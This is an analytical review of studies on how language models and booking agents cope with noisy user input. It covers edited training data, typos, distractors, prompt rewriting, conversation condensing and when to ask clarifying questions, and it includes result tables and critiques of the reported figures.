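Joshi and He sorted the edits by form. A lexical edit swaps a few words for others of the same part of speech, and a "resemantic" edit replaces a short phrase. The other types insert words, delete words, change a quantity or change a negation. They trained RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, on 700 original examples from the SNLI collection plus 700 edited versions, all of one type. The baseline was the same model trained on 1,400 ordinary examples, so the amount of training was equal. The first row below gives the baseline's accuracy in per cent, and the other rows give the gain or loss relative to it in percentage points.

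| Edits in training | Lexical | Insert | Resemantic | Quantity | Negation | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Lexical | +4.5 | −6.3 | −5.3 | −4.5 | −3.3 | −4.0 |
| Insert | −7.3 | +4.4 | −6.2 | −8.1 | −14.3 | +4.0 |
| Resemantic | +2.0 | +1.5 | −1.5 | −3.1 | −2.5 | +4.4 |

Training lowered accuracy in 11 of the 15 combinations where the test edits differed from the training edits. For example, training on insertions lowered accuracy on negations by 14 points. Joshi and He identify resemantic edits as the exception, and suggest that they transfer because replacing a phrase is a broad category that includes replacing a word. But resemantic training raised accuracy on the five other types by only about half a point on average, and did slightly worse than the baseline on resemantic edits themselves. Accuracy also varied by several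 points between repeated runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

A second experiment used BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and came out quite differently.

| Edits in training | Lexical | Negation | Resemantic | Quantity | Insert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 65.8 | 62.6 | 69.0 | 61.0 | 57.1 |
| Lexical | +11.6 | +1.7 | +11.8 | +9.8 | +9.7 |
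| Negation | −2.6 | +10.3 | −2.2 | +0.8 | +8.3 |
| Resemantic | +6.5 | +2.3 | +6.6 | +9.0 | +7.8 |

On BoolQ, 10 of the 12 cross-type results are gains, and lexical training helped with resemantic edits more than resemantic training did. Joshi and He emphasise that models still did better on the type they had trained on, which holds on average, but the contrast with SNLI seems just as important. One likely reason for it is that edited examples made up half of the SNLI training set but only 7% of the BoolQ one (683 of 9,427), so the BoolQ models still trained mostly on unedited examples. The BoolQ baseline was also weak on edited questions of every type, which left more room for general improvement.

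### Why partial coverage can backfire

Joshi and He explain the losses with a simple linear model. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each example has robust features, which always correlate with the label, and spurious features, which correlate with it in the training data but may not later. The robust features have mean yμᵣ, the spurious features have mean yμₛ, and both have variance 1. We assume that μᵣ and μₛ each have length 1.

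1. On ordinary data, both sets of features rise and fall with the label. Least-squares regression can't tell them apart and gives them weights μᵣ/3 and μₛ/3. An ideal model would use μᵣ/2 and zero.
2. Now add an edited copy of every example. The edit moves the robust features by −2yμᵣ, to where the opposite class sits, and flips the label. The spurious features stay where they were, so across the two copies they go equally often with either label. Regression gives them zero weight, as it should.
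3. Suppose instead that the edits touch only some of the robust features. The untouched ones also stay put while the label flips. They look exactly like spurious features, and regression discards them too.

Whether this does more harm than good depends on how much of the robust signal the edits cover. Call that share a, the squared length of the edited part of μᵣ. Measure error as the average squared gap from the ideal model's predictions, on test data where the spurious features no longer go with the label. Ordinary training has an error of 1/6, and training on partial edits has an error of

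(1 − a) / (2(1 + a)).

The second is larger whenever a is below 0.5. Joshi and He put the break-even point at about 0.77, but the assumptions they list give 0.5. The lower figure still supports the conclusion that edits covering a small part of what matters can leave a model worse off than no edits. When a is 0.2, the error is double that of ordinary training.

The argument doesn't apply directly to typos. Training on edits that change the right answer teaches a model to react more to changes in the text, but a typo doesn't change the right answer, so training on typos teaches the model to react less.

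If missing coverage is the problem, training on more types of edit should help. Joshi and He started with insertions and added other types one at a time, keeping the training set at 1,400 examples. Accuracy on MNLI, a similar task with more varied text, rose as they added types. But insertions were the worst type for transfer in the SNLI matrix, so part of the rise may come from insertions making up less of the training set.

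The benefit was also limited to small training sets and weaker models. Beyond about 2,000 examples, ordinary data did better. Training on the edited data left BERT's MNLI score close to its baseline (60.2% against 59.7%) but lowered the newer RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 70.0%. Training on edits also made models easier to mislead with irrelevant text. When the testers added "and false is not true" to sentences that contradicted nothing, accuracy was 49.6% after training on edits and 57.5% after ordinary training. The edited examples had strengthened an association between "not" and contradiction.

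### Typos against changed facts

Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2023) tested both sorts of change in *Evaluating Concurrent Robustness of Language Models Across Diverse Challenge Sets*. Their models judged whether a statement was true of a table, such as one listing a comic's publication details. Typos and paraphrases kept the statement's meaning. Changes to a negation, a number or a place could make a true statement false. The team took a RoBERTa model already trained on the task, trained it further on 500 examples of one type of change, and tested it on 1,000 examples of each type.

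| Extra training on | Typos | Paraphrase | Negation | Number | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (accuracy) | 57.3 | 67.1 | 46.9 | 67.2 | 70.2 |
| Typos | +1.9 | +1.2 | −3.2 | −2.9 | −4.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.0 | −0.3 | −6.1 | +3.1 | −2.4 |
| Negation | −4.5 | −4.7 | +25.0 | +2.4 | −0.5 |
| Number | −10.0 | −9.5 | +2.7 | +18.2 | +12.8 |
| Place | −9.9 | −13.6 | +7.0 | +17.4 | +15.9 |

Training on changed numbers and training on changed places have almost the same effect. This fits the conjecture that methods transfer between kinds of noise that call for the same response, since in both cases the model must notice that one fact no longer matches the table. Training on typos may help a little with paraphrases, and vice versa, but gains of about a point are within sampling error. Training on either of these two groups mostly hurts performance on the other.

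Part of the apparent transfer could come from the model becoming too likely to label any statement false. Consistent with this, training on changed places also cut accuracy on unaltered statements from 73% to 56%. The baseline also had no extra training, so the comparison is not with a model trained on an equal amount of clean data.

Gupta and colleagues also tested the model on types of corruption it had not been trained on. Training on negations, numbers and places together lowered its accuracy from 57% to 48% on typos and from 67% to 54% on paraphrases. Training on typos and numbers raised accuracy by about 8 points on changed places, did not improve it on negations, and lowered it by about 3 points on paraphrases.

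Training on all five types avoided the large losses and raised average accuracy by 8.5 points. Nearly all of that gain came from negations, numbers and places. Accuracy on typos and paraphrases fell slightly, even though both were in the training data.

The team then tested these five-type models on a sixth, unseen type of noise, in which two words are swapped ("was inside born of the US"). Accuracy on this test was 79% before any of this training, 73.4% after training with 100 examples per type, and 74.6% with 500. The team concludes from the rise between 100 and 500 examples that mixed training improves robustness to unseen noise, but the test gives no evidence of a gain over the original 79%. The apparent loss could be chance, because with only about 100 test sentences the standard error is around 4 points.

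### Noisy requests to a booking system

The experiment closest to dialogue tests slot filling, in which a system picks out the details it needs from a request, such as the city and the date. In *Revisit Input Perturbation Problems for LLMs*, Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested that year's ChatGPT on requests with typos, speech-recognition errors, paraphrase, simplification or padding. They put ten worked examples in its prompt rather than retraining it. The examples were either full sentences or single labelled phrases, taken from clean text or from text that a program had corrupted by altering letters, words and whole sentences. The scores are F1, which combines the share of needed details the model finds with the share of its answers that are correct.

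| Examples in the prompt | Clean | Typos | Speech errors | Paraphrase | Simplified | Verbose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71 | 41 | 60 | 56 | 66 | 56 |
| Clean sentences | 77 | 59 | 68 | 59 | 74 | 58 |
| Corrupted sentences | 68 | 65 | 71 | 59 | 73 | 62 |
| Clean phrases | 74 | 62 | 55 | 76 | 71 | 72 |
| Corrupted phrases | 78 | 59 | 59 | 66 | 70 | 65 |

Adding clean example sentences to the prompt raised the score on typos by 18 points, and corrupting them added 6 more, so most of the large gain that Dong and colleagues stress over a prompt with no examples did not come from the noise. The corruptions did not include verbosity, although one of them, randomly inserted words, comes close to it. On verbose requests, corrupted examples scored 4 points higher than clean ones when the examples were sentences and 7 points lower when they were phrases. Each score rests on only 30 requests,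 so neither difference means much.

The team built four further tests that combined kinds of noise. On these tasks, ChatGPT without examples scored 60 on clean requests, 42 with typos, 35 with speech errors, 46 with an irrelevant sentence added, and 26 with all three at once. Sentence examples raised that last score from 26 to 31, a smaller gain than the nearly 8 points they added on clean requests.

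For comparison, Dong and colleagues report scores for two earlier methods that train much smaller models on corrupted text. Those models scored 67 to 68 on typos and 85 to 92 on the other single noises, far above ChatGPT's scores. Without scores for clean-trained versions of the same models, it is unclear how much the corrupted training contributed.

Gupta and colleagues found something similar with GPT-3.5, using five prompts that each described one kind of disturbance and gave examples of it. Compared with a bare prompt, all five raised accuracy on typos, paraphrases and negations, but only the prompt about typos raised it on numbers and places. A prompt with the same number of ordinary worked examples averaged 64% accuracy across the five kinds of disturbance. The prompt about typos averaged 67%, and the other four averaged between 61% and 63%.

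### Fine-tuning on noisy instructions

Some recent methods have a model clean up a message before answering it. Others change the model, most simply by corrupting the instructions it trains on. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (Alajrami, Tan and Aletras, 2025) used about 123,000 instructions with model answers and corrupted 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the instructions. It applied six corruptions in equal shares: deleting common function words, deleting random words, shuffling, replacing, inserting and misspelling. All the training sets were the same size, so the uncorrupted one is a proper control.

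The tests were general knowledge questions (MMLU), reasoning puzzles (BBH) and school maths (GSM8K). The table shows the percentage of correct answers when every test instruction was noisy, after training on clean instructions and after training on fully corrupted ones.

| Model | MMLU: clean | Noisy | BBH: clean | Noisy | GSM8K: clean | Noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.9 | 69.2 | 50.6 | 53.8 | 44.6 | 45.1 |
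| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.7 | 61.2 | 56.5 | 56.8 | 28.1 | 27.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 80.5 | 80.6 | 70.8 | 70.8 | 55.0 | 55.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71.4 | 72.8 | 70.1 | 70.8 | 47.5 | 48.8 |

The average gain is 0.7 points. The largest gain, for Qwen2.5-7B on the reasoning puzzles, is mostly an avoided loss, because the model scored 54.9% before any fine-tuning and training on clean instructions lowered that score. On the maths test, corrupting a quarter of the instructions cut the clean-trained Qwen2.5-7B's score from 81% to 13%, but corrupting the rest raised it to 45%. Scores would rise this way if the marking had counted only the corrupted problems, so the figures for partly corrupted tests are best disregarded.

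Alajrami and colleagues use the same six corruptions in training and in the tests and pool the scores, so we can't tell from their results which corruptions the models handled better or whether training on one would have helped with another. They did train Llama 3.1 8B on single corruptions, but tested those versions only on clean instructions. One of these results suggests that the models may not have been learning to interpret noisy text. After training with the words of every instruction in random order, the model scored 62.3% on the reasoning puzzles, against 60.9% after clean training. The shuffling left the material accompanying each instruction intact, so a model could often work out the task from that material and pay less attention to the instruction. This would be a problem for a booking agent, because the user's message is usually the only statement of the task.

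### Comparing each noisy prompt with its clean version

CoIPO, a method that Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Towards Self-Robust LLMs* in March 2026, gives a model more to learn from than the right answer. Each training step uses three prompts: a clean one, a corrupted copy of it, and a clean prompt for some unrelated task. The method attaches the correct answer to the first task to all three, and records the probabilities the model assigns at each word of that answer. It then minimises

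L = KL(corrupted ‖ clean) − KL(corrupted ‖ unrelated).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. Lowering L makes the model treat the corrupted prompt more like its clean version and less like the unrelated one. Without the second term, a model could lower L by responding to every prompt in the same way. CoIPO is short for a contrastive form of "inverse direct preference optimization". It compares two prompts for one answer, while direct preference optimization, a common training method, compares two answers to one prompt.

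The team trained two models, Alpaca (a version of the 2023 model LLaMA-7B) and Qwen2.5-7B, on 25 collections of language tasks, corrupting each prompt in one of four ways chosen at random. They compared CoIPO with ordinary fine-tuning on corrupted prompts and with CoIN, an earlier contrastive method. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five tasks such as judging whether two questions mean the same thing.

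| Corruption | Alpaca: fine-tuned | CoIN | CoIPO | Qwen: fine-tuned | CoIN | CoIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3 | 61.9 | 67.0 | 77.9 | 82.9 | 83.9 |
| Misspellings | 54.1 | 54.8 | 61.0 | 78.0 | 81.8 | 83.9 |
| Word substitutions | 53.9 | 56.1 | 62.2 | 75.0 | 80.0 | 82.3 |
| Random strings | 54.7 | 60.4 | 65.4 | 76.8 | 81.8 | 84.0 |
| Irrelevant phrases | 53.7 | 59.8 | 63.9 | 76.5 | 80.9 | 83.2 |

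CoIPO's headline gain of 3.64 points is its average advantage over CoIN across clean and corrupted prompts (5.3 points for Alpaca and 2.0 for Qwen). For Alpaca, the advantage is about as large on clean prompts as on corrupted ones, so CoIPO mainly made the model better at the tasks. For Qwen, it is 1.0 point on clean prompts and 2.2 on corrupted ones, which looks more like robustness. CoIPO's lead over ordinary fine-tuning on corrupted prompts shrinks with model size, from 6.6 points for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen to 4.1 at 14 billion and 1.0 at 72 billion.

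All four corruptions used in testing were also in the training data, and the team did not train a control on clean prompts alone. Some of the corruptions go beyond surface errors. In the published example of word substitution, an instruction to judge a sentence's "grammar" becomes one to judge its "typist", so the reader can infer what the writer wanted only from the surrounding words.

There is a theoretical reason to expect a newer method to protect against kinds of noise it wasn't trained on. In *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) train models to summarise articles. Their method splits each summary into segments, matches the segments produced from clean and corrupted versions of an article, and penalises those whose meaning differs most. It also penalises large changes to the model's weights, on the theory that a model that stays close to its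 original weights is less likely to overfit to the particular noise in its training.

Li and colleagues tested this by changing the type of article between training and testing while keeping the kinds of noise the same. They trained a small model, BART-base, on news and had it summarise biomedical papers. Typos lowered its score for overlap with reference summaries by 0.1%, and paraphrases lowered it by 6.6%. With SMART, an earlier method, the drops were 1.4% and 13.9%. They also trained and tested Mistral-7B, their largest model, on biomedical papers. For typos, synonyms and paraphrases, its overlap score fell less than under SMART, but the meaning of its summaries changed more. They suggest that limiting the weight changes may also help with unseen kinds of noise, but they did not leave a kind out of training to check.

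## How far do prompts and input clean-up go?

Developers can also try to handle user noise without changing the model's weights. They can put a warning in the agent's prompt, have a language model rewrite each message before the agent acts on it, or condense or restate the conversation as it grows. These methods are cheaper than training, and most of them work with models whose weights are not public.

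### One noisy message, four treatments

Suppose the customer from the flight example writes a message with three faults:

> Bok one econmy seat form Boston to Denvr on the 8 am nonstp, and chrage my Visa. I can't leave before noon.

Several words are misspelt, the date is missing, and the 8 a.m. flight conflicts with the last sentence. An ideal agent would understand the misspelt words and ask about the missing date and the conflict.

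A developer can add a warning to the agent's prompt, for example that users may mistype or mention irrelevant details. This leaves the message unchanged, so the agent still has all the evidence, including the clash, but the warning adds no information about this customer. A prompt can also tell the agent to ask questions, and the benefit then depends on what it asks.

Rewriting adds a step before the agent, in which a language model corrects the message and returns "Book one economy seat from Boston to Denver on the 8 a.m. nonstop, and charge my Visa. I can't leave before noon." In the iterative version, the model keeps correcting its own output until nothing changes. A careful rewrite leaves the agent to deal with the missing date and the conflict between the 8 a.m. flight and leaving after noon. But a looser rewrite might request "the first nonstop after noon", and the agent would have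 no record that the customer had named the 8 a.m. flight.

Condensing matters once the conversation has some history. Suppose the agent assumed Friday and listed flights, and the customer then chatted about the weather in Denver. A condenser replaces those turns with a short summary. A summary that leaves out the weather may help the agent, but one that leaves out the noon limit or records Friday as the customer's choice would not.

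Restating repeats the customer's own words. Laban and colleagues tried two versions in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. In SNOWBALL, each new message begins with "Just to reiterate" and a list of everything the user has said so far. RECAP adds one such list at the end of the conversation.

The table shows what each method could reach in principle.

| Method | Surface errors | Irrelevant material | Missing detail | Contradiction |
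|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Yes, if the model can read them | Yes | Only by prompting a question or a look-up | Only by prompting the agent to check |
| Rewriting | Yes | Yes, by deleting it | No, and may invent one | No, and may hide it |
| Condensing | Yes | Yes, by deleting it | Only if it came up earlier | No, and may hide it |
| Restating | No | No, and repeats it | Only if it came up earlier | May make it easier to spot |

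None of these methods can detect a false premise such as the non-existent travel credit, although a warning could remind the agent to check the account.

### Correcting spelling and wording

*Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* (Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues, 2025) is the main test of iterative self-denoising, in which a model cleans up its own input. (*Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (2023) used an earlier method with a similar name, which asked the model to fill in masked words.) Agrawal and colleagues damaged the fixed instruction given to a text classifier, not messages from users. One program altered letters, turning "Evaluate" into "Evaluane", and another swapped words for near-synonyms, turning "Evaluate the sentiment" into "Estimating the emotion". Both searched for the edits that lowered accuracy most.

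The team told the model to return the undamaged sentence and gave it three worked examples. They repeated this until the text stopped changing, up to five times. The table shows the percentage of accuracy lost to the damage, averaged over Llama 3 8B and Flan-T5 Large on three tasks.

| Method | Altered letters | Swapped words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7 | 17.4 |
| One correction | 1.6 | 13.0 |
| Repeated correction | 1.5 | 12.5 |
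| Repeated correction by a fine-tuned model | 3.0 | 7.2 |

Repeated correction removed about four-fifths of the accuracy loss from altered letters but only slightly more than a quarter of the loss from swapped words. Most of the benefit came from the first round. Correction barely changed accuracy on undamaged instructions, which was 80.0% with correction and 80.1% without it.

All three worked examples show swapped words, yet the method did better on altered letters. The models probably already knew how to spell, so this may not be transfer from the examples to an unseen kind of noise. "Evaluane" has one obvious correction, while "Estimating the emotion" is ordinary English with little sign of what the writer first wrote. Agrawal and colleagues report no scores without the examples, so it is unclear how much the examples contributed. The fine-tuned corrector did much better than this method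 on swapped words and somewhat worse on altered letters, but its training data included both kinds of noise.

Yang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Code LLMs*, tried the same method on requests for code, using three coding models (DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B and 6.7B, and Qwen2.5-Coder 32B) and three benchmarks. Averaging their nine results for each kind of noise gives the following changes in success, in percentage points.

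| Who corrects the request | Altered letters | Changed words | Paraphrased paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coding model itself | +1.1 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B, a much larger model | +0.8 | −1.3 | −12.6 |

The larger model's rewrites of paraphrased requests never helped. In the worst case, success fell from 46.6% to 0.2%, and even without that case the average drop was more than 8 points. A paraphrase contains few errors to correct, so rewriting it thoroughly can do little good and can easily omit a requirement.

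Yang, Nguyen and colleagues propose using the cleaned-up request only during training. Their method briefly trains the model on noisy requests, rewarding code that resembles what it most often writes for the cleaned-up version. This changes the weights, but it also provides a small test of transfer. They trained the 1.3B model on paraphrased requests and tested it on other noise, using a benchmark of 164 problems. Success rose by 0.7 points (about one problem) with altered letters and 1.8 points (about three problems) with changed words. Training on the matching noise raised success by 2.5 and 4.8 points. The gains from training on paraphrases could easily be chance, and the comparison model had no extra training.

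### Rewriting real customers' messages

Zhang and Yu (2025) compared rewriting with training on real messages to a company's chatbots in *Mind the Gap*. They first had Claude 3.5 Sonnet score customers' messages for style. Messages to human agents scored 14.5% higher for politeness and 5.3% higher for grammar than messages to chatbots, but were no clearer or more informative, so the two kinds of message differ mostly in form.

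Zhang and Yu trained Mistral-7B, a 2023 model, to tell from a customer's first message what the customer wanted. They trained it on 13,000 messages to human agents and tested it on 1,357 messages to chatbots. At run time, they scored each message for grammar, politeness and vocabulary, and if any score was low, Claude rewrote the message in the style of the training messages. They also trained versions of the model on messages that Claude had made terser or more polished. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to the model trained on the original messages.

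| Method | Relative change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite messages at run time | −1.9% |
| Train on terse versions only | −2.6% |
| Train on polished versions only | −1.8% |
| Train on original, terse and polished versions | +2.9% |

The loss from rewriting is small, at most about 26 of the 1,357 messages, but rewriting failed to help even with surface differences, the kind of noise it suits best. Zhang and Yu suggest that it removed subtle clues to what the customer wanted. The results may also differ from those of Agrawal and colleagues because there was less to repair. Agrawal and colleagues searched for the most harmful edits, whereas most of these customers probably wrote messages the model could already understand.

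Training on terse messages alone also failed, even though real chatbot messages are terse, possibly because the artificial messages exaggerated the style. Their grammar scores were 15.8% below those of the original messages, about three times the difference found in real messages. Mixed training did best, but it combined three datasets and seems to have used three times as many examples, so variety may not explain the whole gain.

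### Irrelevant documents and old conversations

Spelling correction does nothing about material that is well written but irrelevant. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, tested how well models ignore such material and compared several remedies. Their benchmark, NoisyBench, draws on 11 datasets: three of questions about documents, three of reasoning problems, three that test for social bias or undesirable attitudes, and the shop and airline tasks from τ-bench. Each of its 2,766 problems appears alone and after one of three distractors:

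- a random document;
- a random chat history, taken from real conversations with chatbots;
- a "hard negative", which resembles the problem but does not help to solve it.

The chat history is the closest to user noise, since people often raise several unrelated matters in one conversation. The table shows average scores.

| Model | No distractor | Random document | Random chat | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
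| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.6 | 65.2 | 56.9 | 45.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 58.8 | 49.9 | 49.3 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.4 | 45.2 | 46.5 | 32.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

Lee and colleagues highlight a drop of up to 80%, which is the last model's loss with hard negatives. Their average is a harmonic mean, which one very low score can pull down sharply. An ordinary average of the same 11 scores falls by 45%. In other tests, mixtures of distractors did more harm than any single kind, even at the same total length.

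Irrelevant chat also lowered scores on the tasks closest to customer service. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the shop tasks fell from 74.8 to 40.0 after a random chat and to 25.2 after a hard negative. However, the published example of a hard negative for the airline tasks is addressed to the simulated customer and describes frequent-flyer offers the customer half remembers. If the team gave this text to the simulator, it may have confused the simulated customer and caused some of the drop.

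The team then tried to reduce the damage in three of the smaller models. Prompting gave the model instructions for finding and using relevant material in a long context. Supervised fine-tuning trained it to reproduce worked answers. Reinforcement learning rewarded it for correct answers, and a second version, called RARE, also rewarded it for quoting the helpful part of its input. The table gives the average scores.

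| Model and distractor | Untreated | Prompting | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | With RARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, document | 35.7 | 34.8 | 21.2 | 38.1 | 44.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, chat | 34.8 | 32.6 | 21.7 | 39.2 | 40.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, hard negative | 24.6 | 25.0 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| Llama-8B, document | 11.6 | 12.0 | 8.9 | 19.5 | 23.9 |
| Llama-8B, chat | 23.0 | 16.7 | 17.4 | 21.6 | 26.5 |
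| Llama-8B, hard negative | 6.3 | 14.4 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, document | 45.5 | 45.6 | 32.1 | 46.2 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, chat | 49.4 | 48.6 | 34.6 | 50.3 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-30B, hard negative | 41.6 | 42.2 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

(Lee and colleagues print 55.5 for RARE in the first row, but the 11 scores behind it give 44.7.)

Prompting changed the score by no more than about 2 points in seven of the nine rows. Fine-tuning worsened the score in eight, which the team attributes to the model forgetting earlier skills. RARE did best in every row, but it beat no treatment by only 1 to 3 points on the largest model. These small gains are uncertain because the untreated Qwen scores differ between the two tables, by almost 12 points for Qwen3-4B with random chat.

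The team also tried three "context engineering" methods, which repeatedly refine the prompt or keep notes on what has worked. They report little improvement. These methods removed only part of the noise and sometimes discarded information needed for the task. The models doing the clean-up were also vulnerable to noise.

The training data included all three kinds of distractor, so the results do not show whether robustness to one transfers to another. RARE also improved scores on problems with no distractor, so some of its benefit was general. The team did not test a plain warning that the input might be noisy. The closest evidence is Gupta and colleagues' GPT-3.5 test, where most prompts describing a disturbance did no better on average than ordinary worked examples.

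### Condensing a long conversation

*MT-OSC* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) had more success with a method that condenses the conversation as it goes. After every four exchanges, a second model, Llama 3.3 70B, rewrites the user's and the assistant's sides of the history separately, using worked examples of what to keep word for word, merge or drop. A simple rule, based on word counts and overlap, prevents condensing when the history seems too dense to shorten safely. The condensed version replaces the original from the sixth turn onward.

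The tests used tasks that a user reveals in pieces, including maths problems, programming, database queries and calls to software functions. The added noise was one or two extra turns containing a repeated message, a filler such as "Hmm", or a diversion (a remark related to the task but not needed for it). Without condensing, diversions lowered scores by 7.88 points, and the other two kinds of noise lowered them by 2.5 to 3 points. The table averages results across the four types of task and six models, including GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Grok 3.

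| Extra turns | Full history, % | Condensed history, % | Gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated message | 71.9 | 75.8 | 3.9 |
| Filler | 71.6 | 75.9 | 4.3 |
| Diversion | 66.6 | 73.3 | 6.7 |

The reported drops imply a score of about 74.5% with the full history and no extra turns. Condensing the history therefore more than recovered the loss from repetitions and fillers, and recovered most of the loss from diversions. But it also raised scores by about 4 points when there were no extra turns. Beyond that general gain, it gave no protection against repetitions or fillers and about 3 points of protection against diversions. Its worked examples already included irrelevant turns, so diversions were not a new kind of noise.

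Condensing also lowers performance on some tasks. In tests of 13 models, including GPT-5, it reduced the average rating for answering a series of questions about one document from 8.7 to 8.0 out of 10. Removing the rule that blocks condensing halved the score for describing tables.

Singh and colleagues object to restating every earlier message because the prompt keeps growing and the model may go back to answering old requests. That would matter most for users who switch tasks. Tack and colleagues avoided the problem in their database test by restating only the current request, but they already knew what the user wanted, which a real system would have to work out.

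### Can clean-up hide a problem from the agent?

A summary can turn a guess into a fact. In an example from Singh and colleagues, a user asks how far Elvis is from his house and mentions that he drove west for five hours. The assistant doesn't know his speed, so it assumes 60 miles an hour. A plain summary attributes both the speed and the resulting 300 miles to the user. The MT-OSC condenser does not, but its summary of the assistant's side still gives the 300 miles without mentioning that the speed was a guess. In the flight example, a summary could similarly record the agent's guess of Friday as the date the customer gave, and the agent would then have no reason to ask.

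Rewriters can also add things the user didn't intend. *WeFair* (2026), which studies rewriting for video search, describes someone who types "crepe cake" and wants to watch videos of people eating. Adding "dairy-free" invents a requirement, while adding "how to make" fits the person's older searches but changes what they are looking for. *WeFair* counts these as separate errors. It also counts leaving a query unchanged when it needs rewriting as a failure.

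None of these studies measures how often a rewriter hides a contradiction by choosing one side, so that risk is an inference from how the methods work. The risk is greatest when the agent receives only the rewritten text. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, a "mediator" model turns the whole conversation into one complete, unambiguous instruction, and the assistant works from that alone. If the customer has asked for both 8 a.m. and after noon, the mediator has to choose between them to produce an unambiguous instruction.

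Simple safeguards may not catch a rewrite that deletes a requirement. Yang, Nguyen and colleagues reject any rewrite that changes the length of a request by more than half. Correcting the spelling in the flight message and deleting "I can't leave before noon" would shorten it by only a fifth, so the rewrite would pass. They acknowledge that missing or inconsistent requirements may call for clarification or refusal instead of a rewrite. Giving the agent both the original message and the rewrite would at least keep the conflict visible.

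## Which kinds of noise can a clarifying question repair?

An agent can ask for a date that the customer never gave, but it cannot recover the date by rewriting the customer's message. In principle, a question can also resolve an ambiguity, a contradiction or a false premise. Whether the agent should ask depends on how likely it is to be wrong, how serious a mistake would be and how useful the answer is likely to be.

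### What a question is worth

Suppose a correct booking is worth 1 to the customer, a wrong one −2, and a question costs 0.1 in time and annoyance. An agent that is right with probability p and books at once earns, on average,

p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2.

If the answer to a clarifying question always leads to the right booking, asking earns 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Booking at once earns only 0.1 when the agent is 70% confident, so it should ask. At 98% confidence, booking at once earns 0.94, so it should book. The two options earn the same at just under 97% confidence.

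Users don't always give useful answers. If only half of the answers are informative, and the agent falls back on its first guess after the others, asking at 70% confidence yields 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.45. That is half the earlier figure but still better than guessing. If a share r of the answers is informative, the advantage of asking over acting is

3r(1 − p) − 0.1,

where 3 is the difference in value between a right booking and a wrong one. At 70% confidence, a question pays as long as more than one answer in nine is informative. (Below two-thirds confidence, a guess is worth less than doing nothing, so an agent that gets no useful answer should stop.)

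Decision theorists call this quantity the value of information, which *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. As *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) points out, a question cannot be worth asking if no answer would change what the agent believes, what it has permission to do, or the value of its later actions. For this reason, it is almost never worth asking a customer who typed "Denvr" whether they mean Denver.

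The calculation so far assumes that a mistake is final. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) also considers acting first and letting the user correct the result. If the agent is only listing flights, having to correct a wrong date might lower the value to the customer from 1 to 0.8. Acting at 70% confidence then yields 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.94, slightly more than asking. A missing date can therefore justify a question before a purchase but not before a search.

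### Can one rule cover every kind of noise?

The formula doesn't depend on the kind of noise, so an agent that knew p and r for each message could use the same rule for missing dates, double meanings, contradictions and false premises. In practice the agent has to estimate both, and its estimates must be accurate for each kind of noise separately.

An agent whose confidence is accurate on average can still fail to ask when it should. Suppose 95% of noisy messages contain only typos and 5% contain a contradiction. The agent is right about 99% of the typos but only 70% of the contradictions, where it picks a side without noticing the conflict. It reports 97.6% confidence every time, which is correct on average and above the break-even point, so it never asks. Never asking is the best policy for typos, but on contradictions it earns the agent 0.1 per request, when asking would earn 0.9.

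Overconfidence is also much more harmful than underconfidence here. An agent that is right 98% of the time but 70% confident asks needlessly and loses 0.04 per request, while one that is right 70% of the time but 98% confident loses 0.8.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turned the rule into a method that works without training. It has four steps:

1. A language model lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability.
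2. It proposes a few questions with a fixed set of answers.
3. For each possible answer, it revises the probabilities and works out the value of the best action.
4. It subtracts the cost of asking, then asks the best question if the result is positive and acts if not.

The experiments tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks: guessing an animal, diagnosing a disease, predicting which flight a traveller would choose, and shopping from requests with details removed. A correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty for asking a question. One of those alternatives asks whenever the model's confidence falls below a fixed threshold, and its best threshold changed with the task and the penalty.

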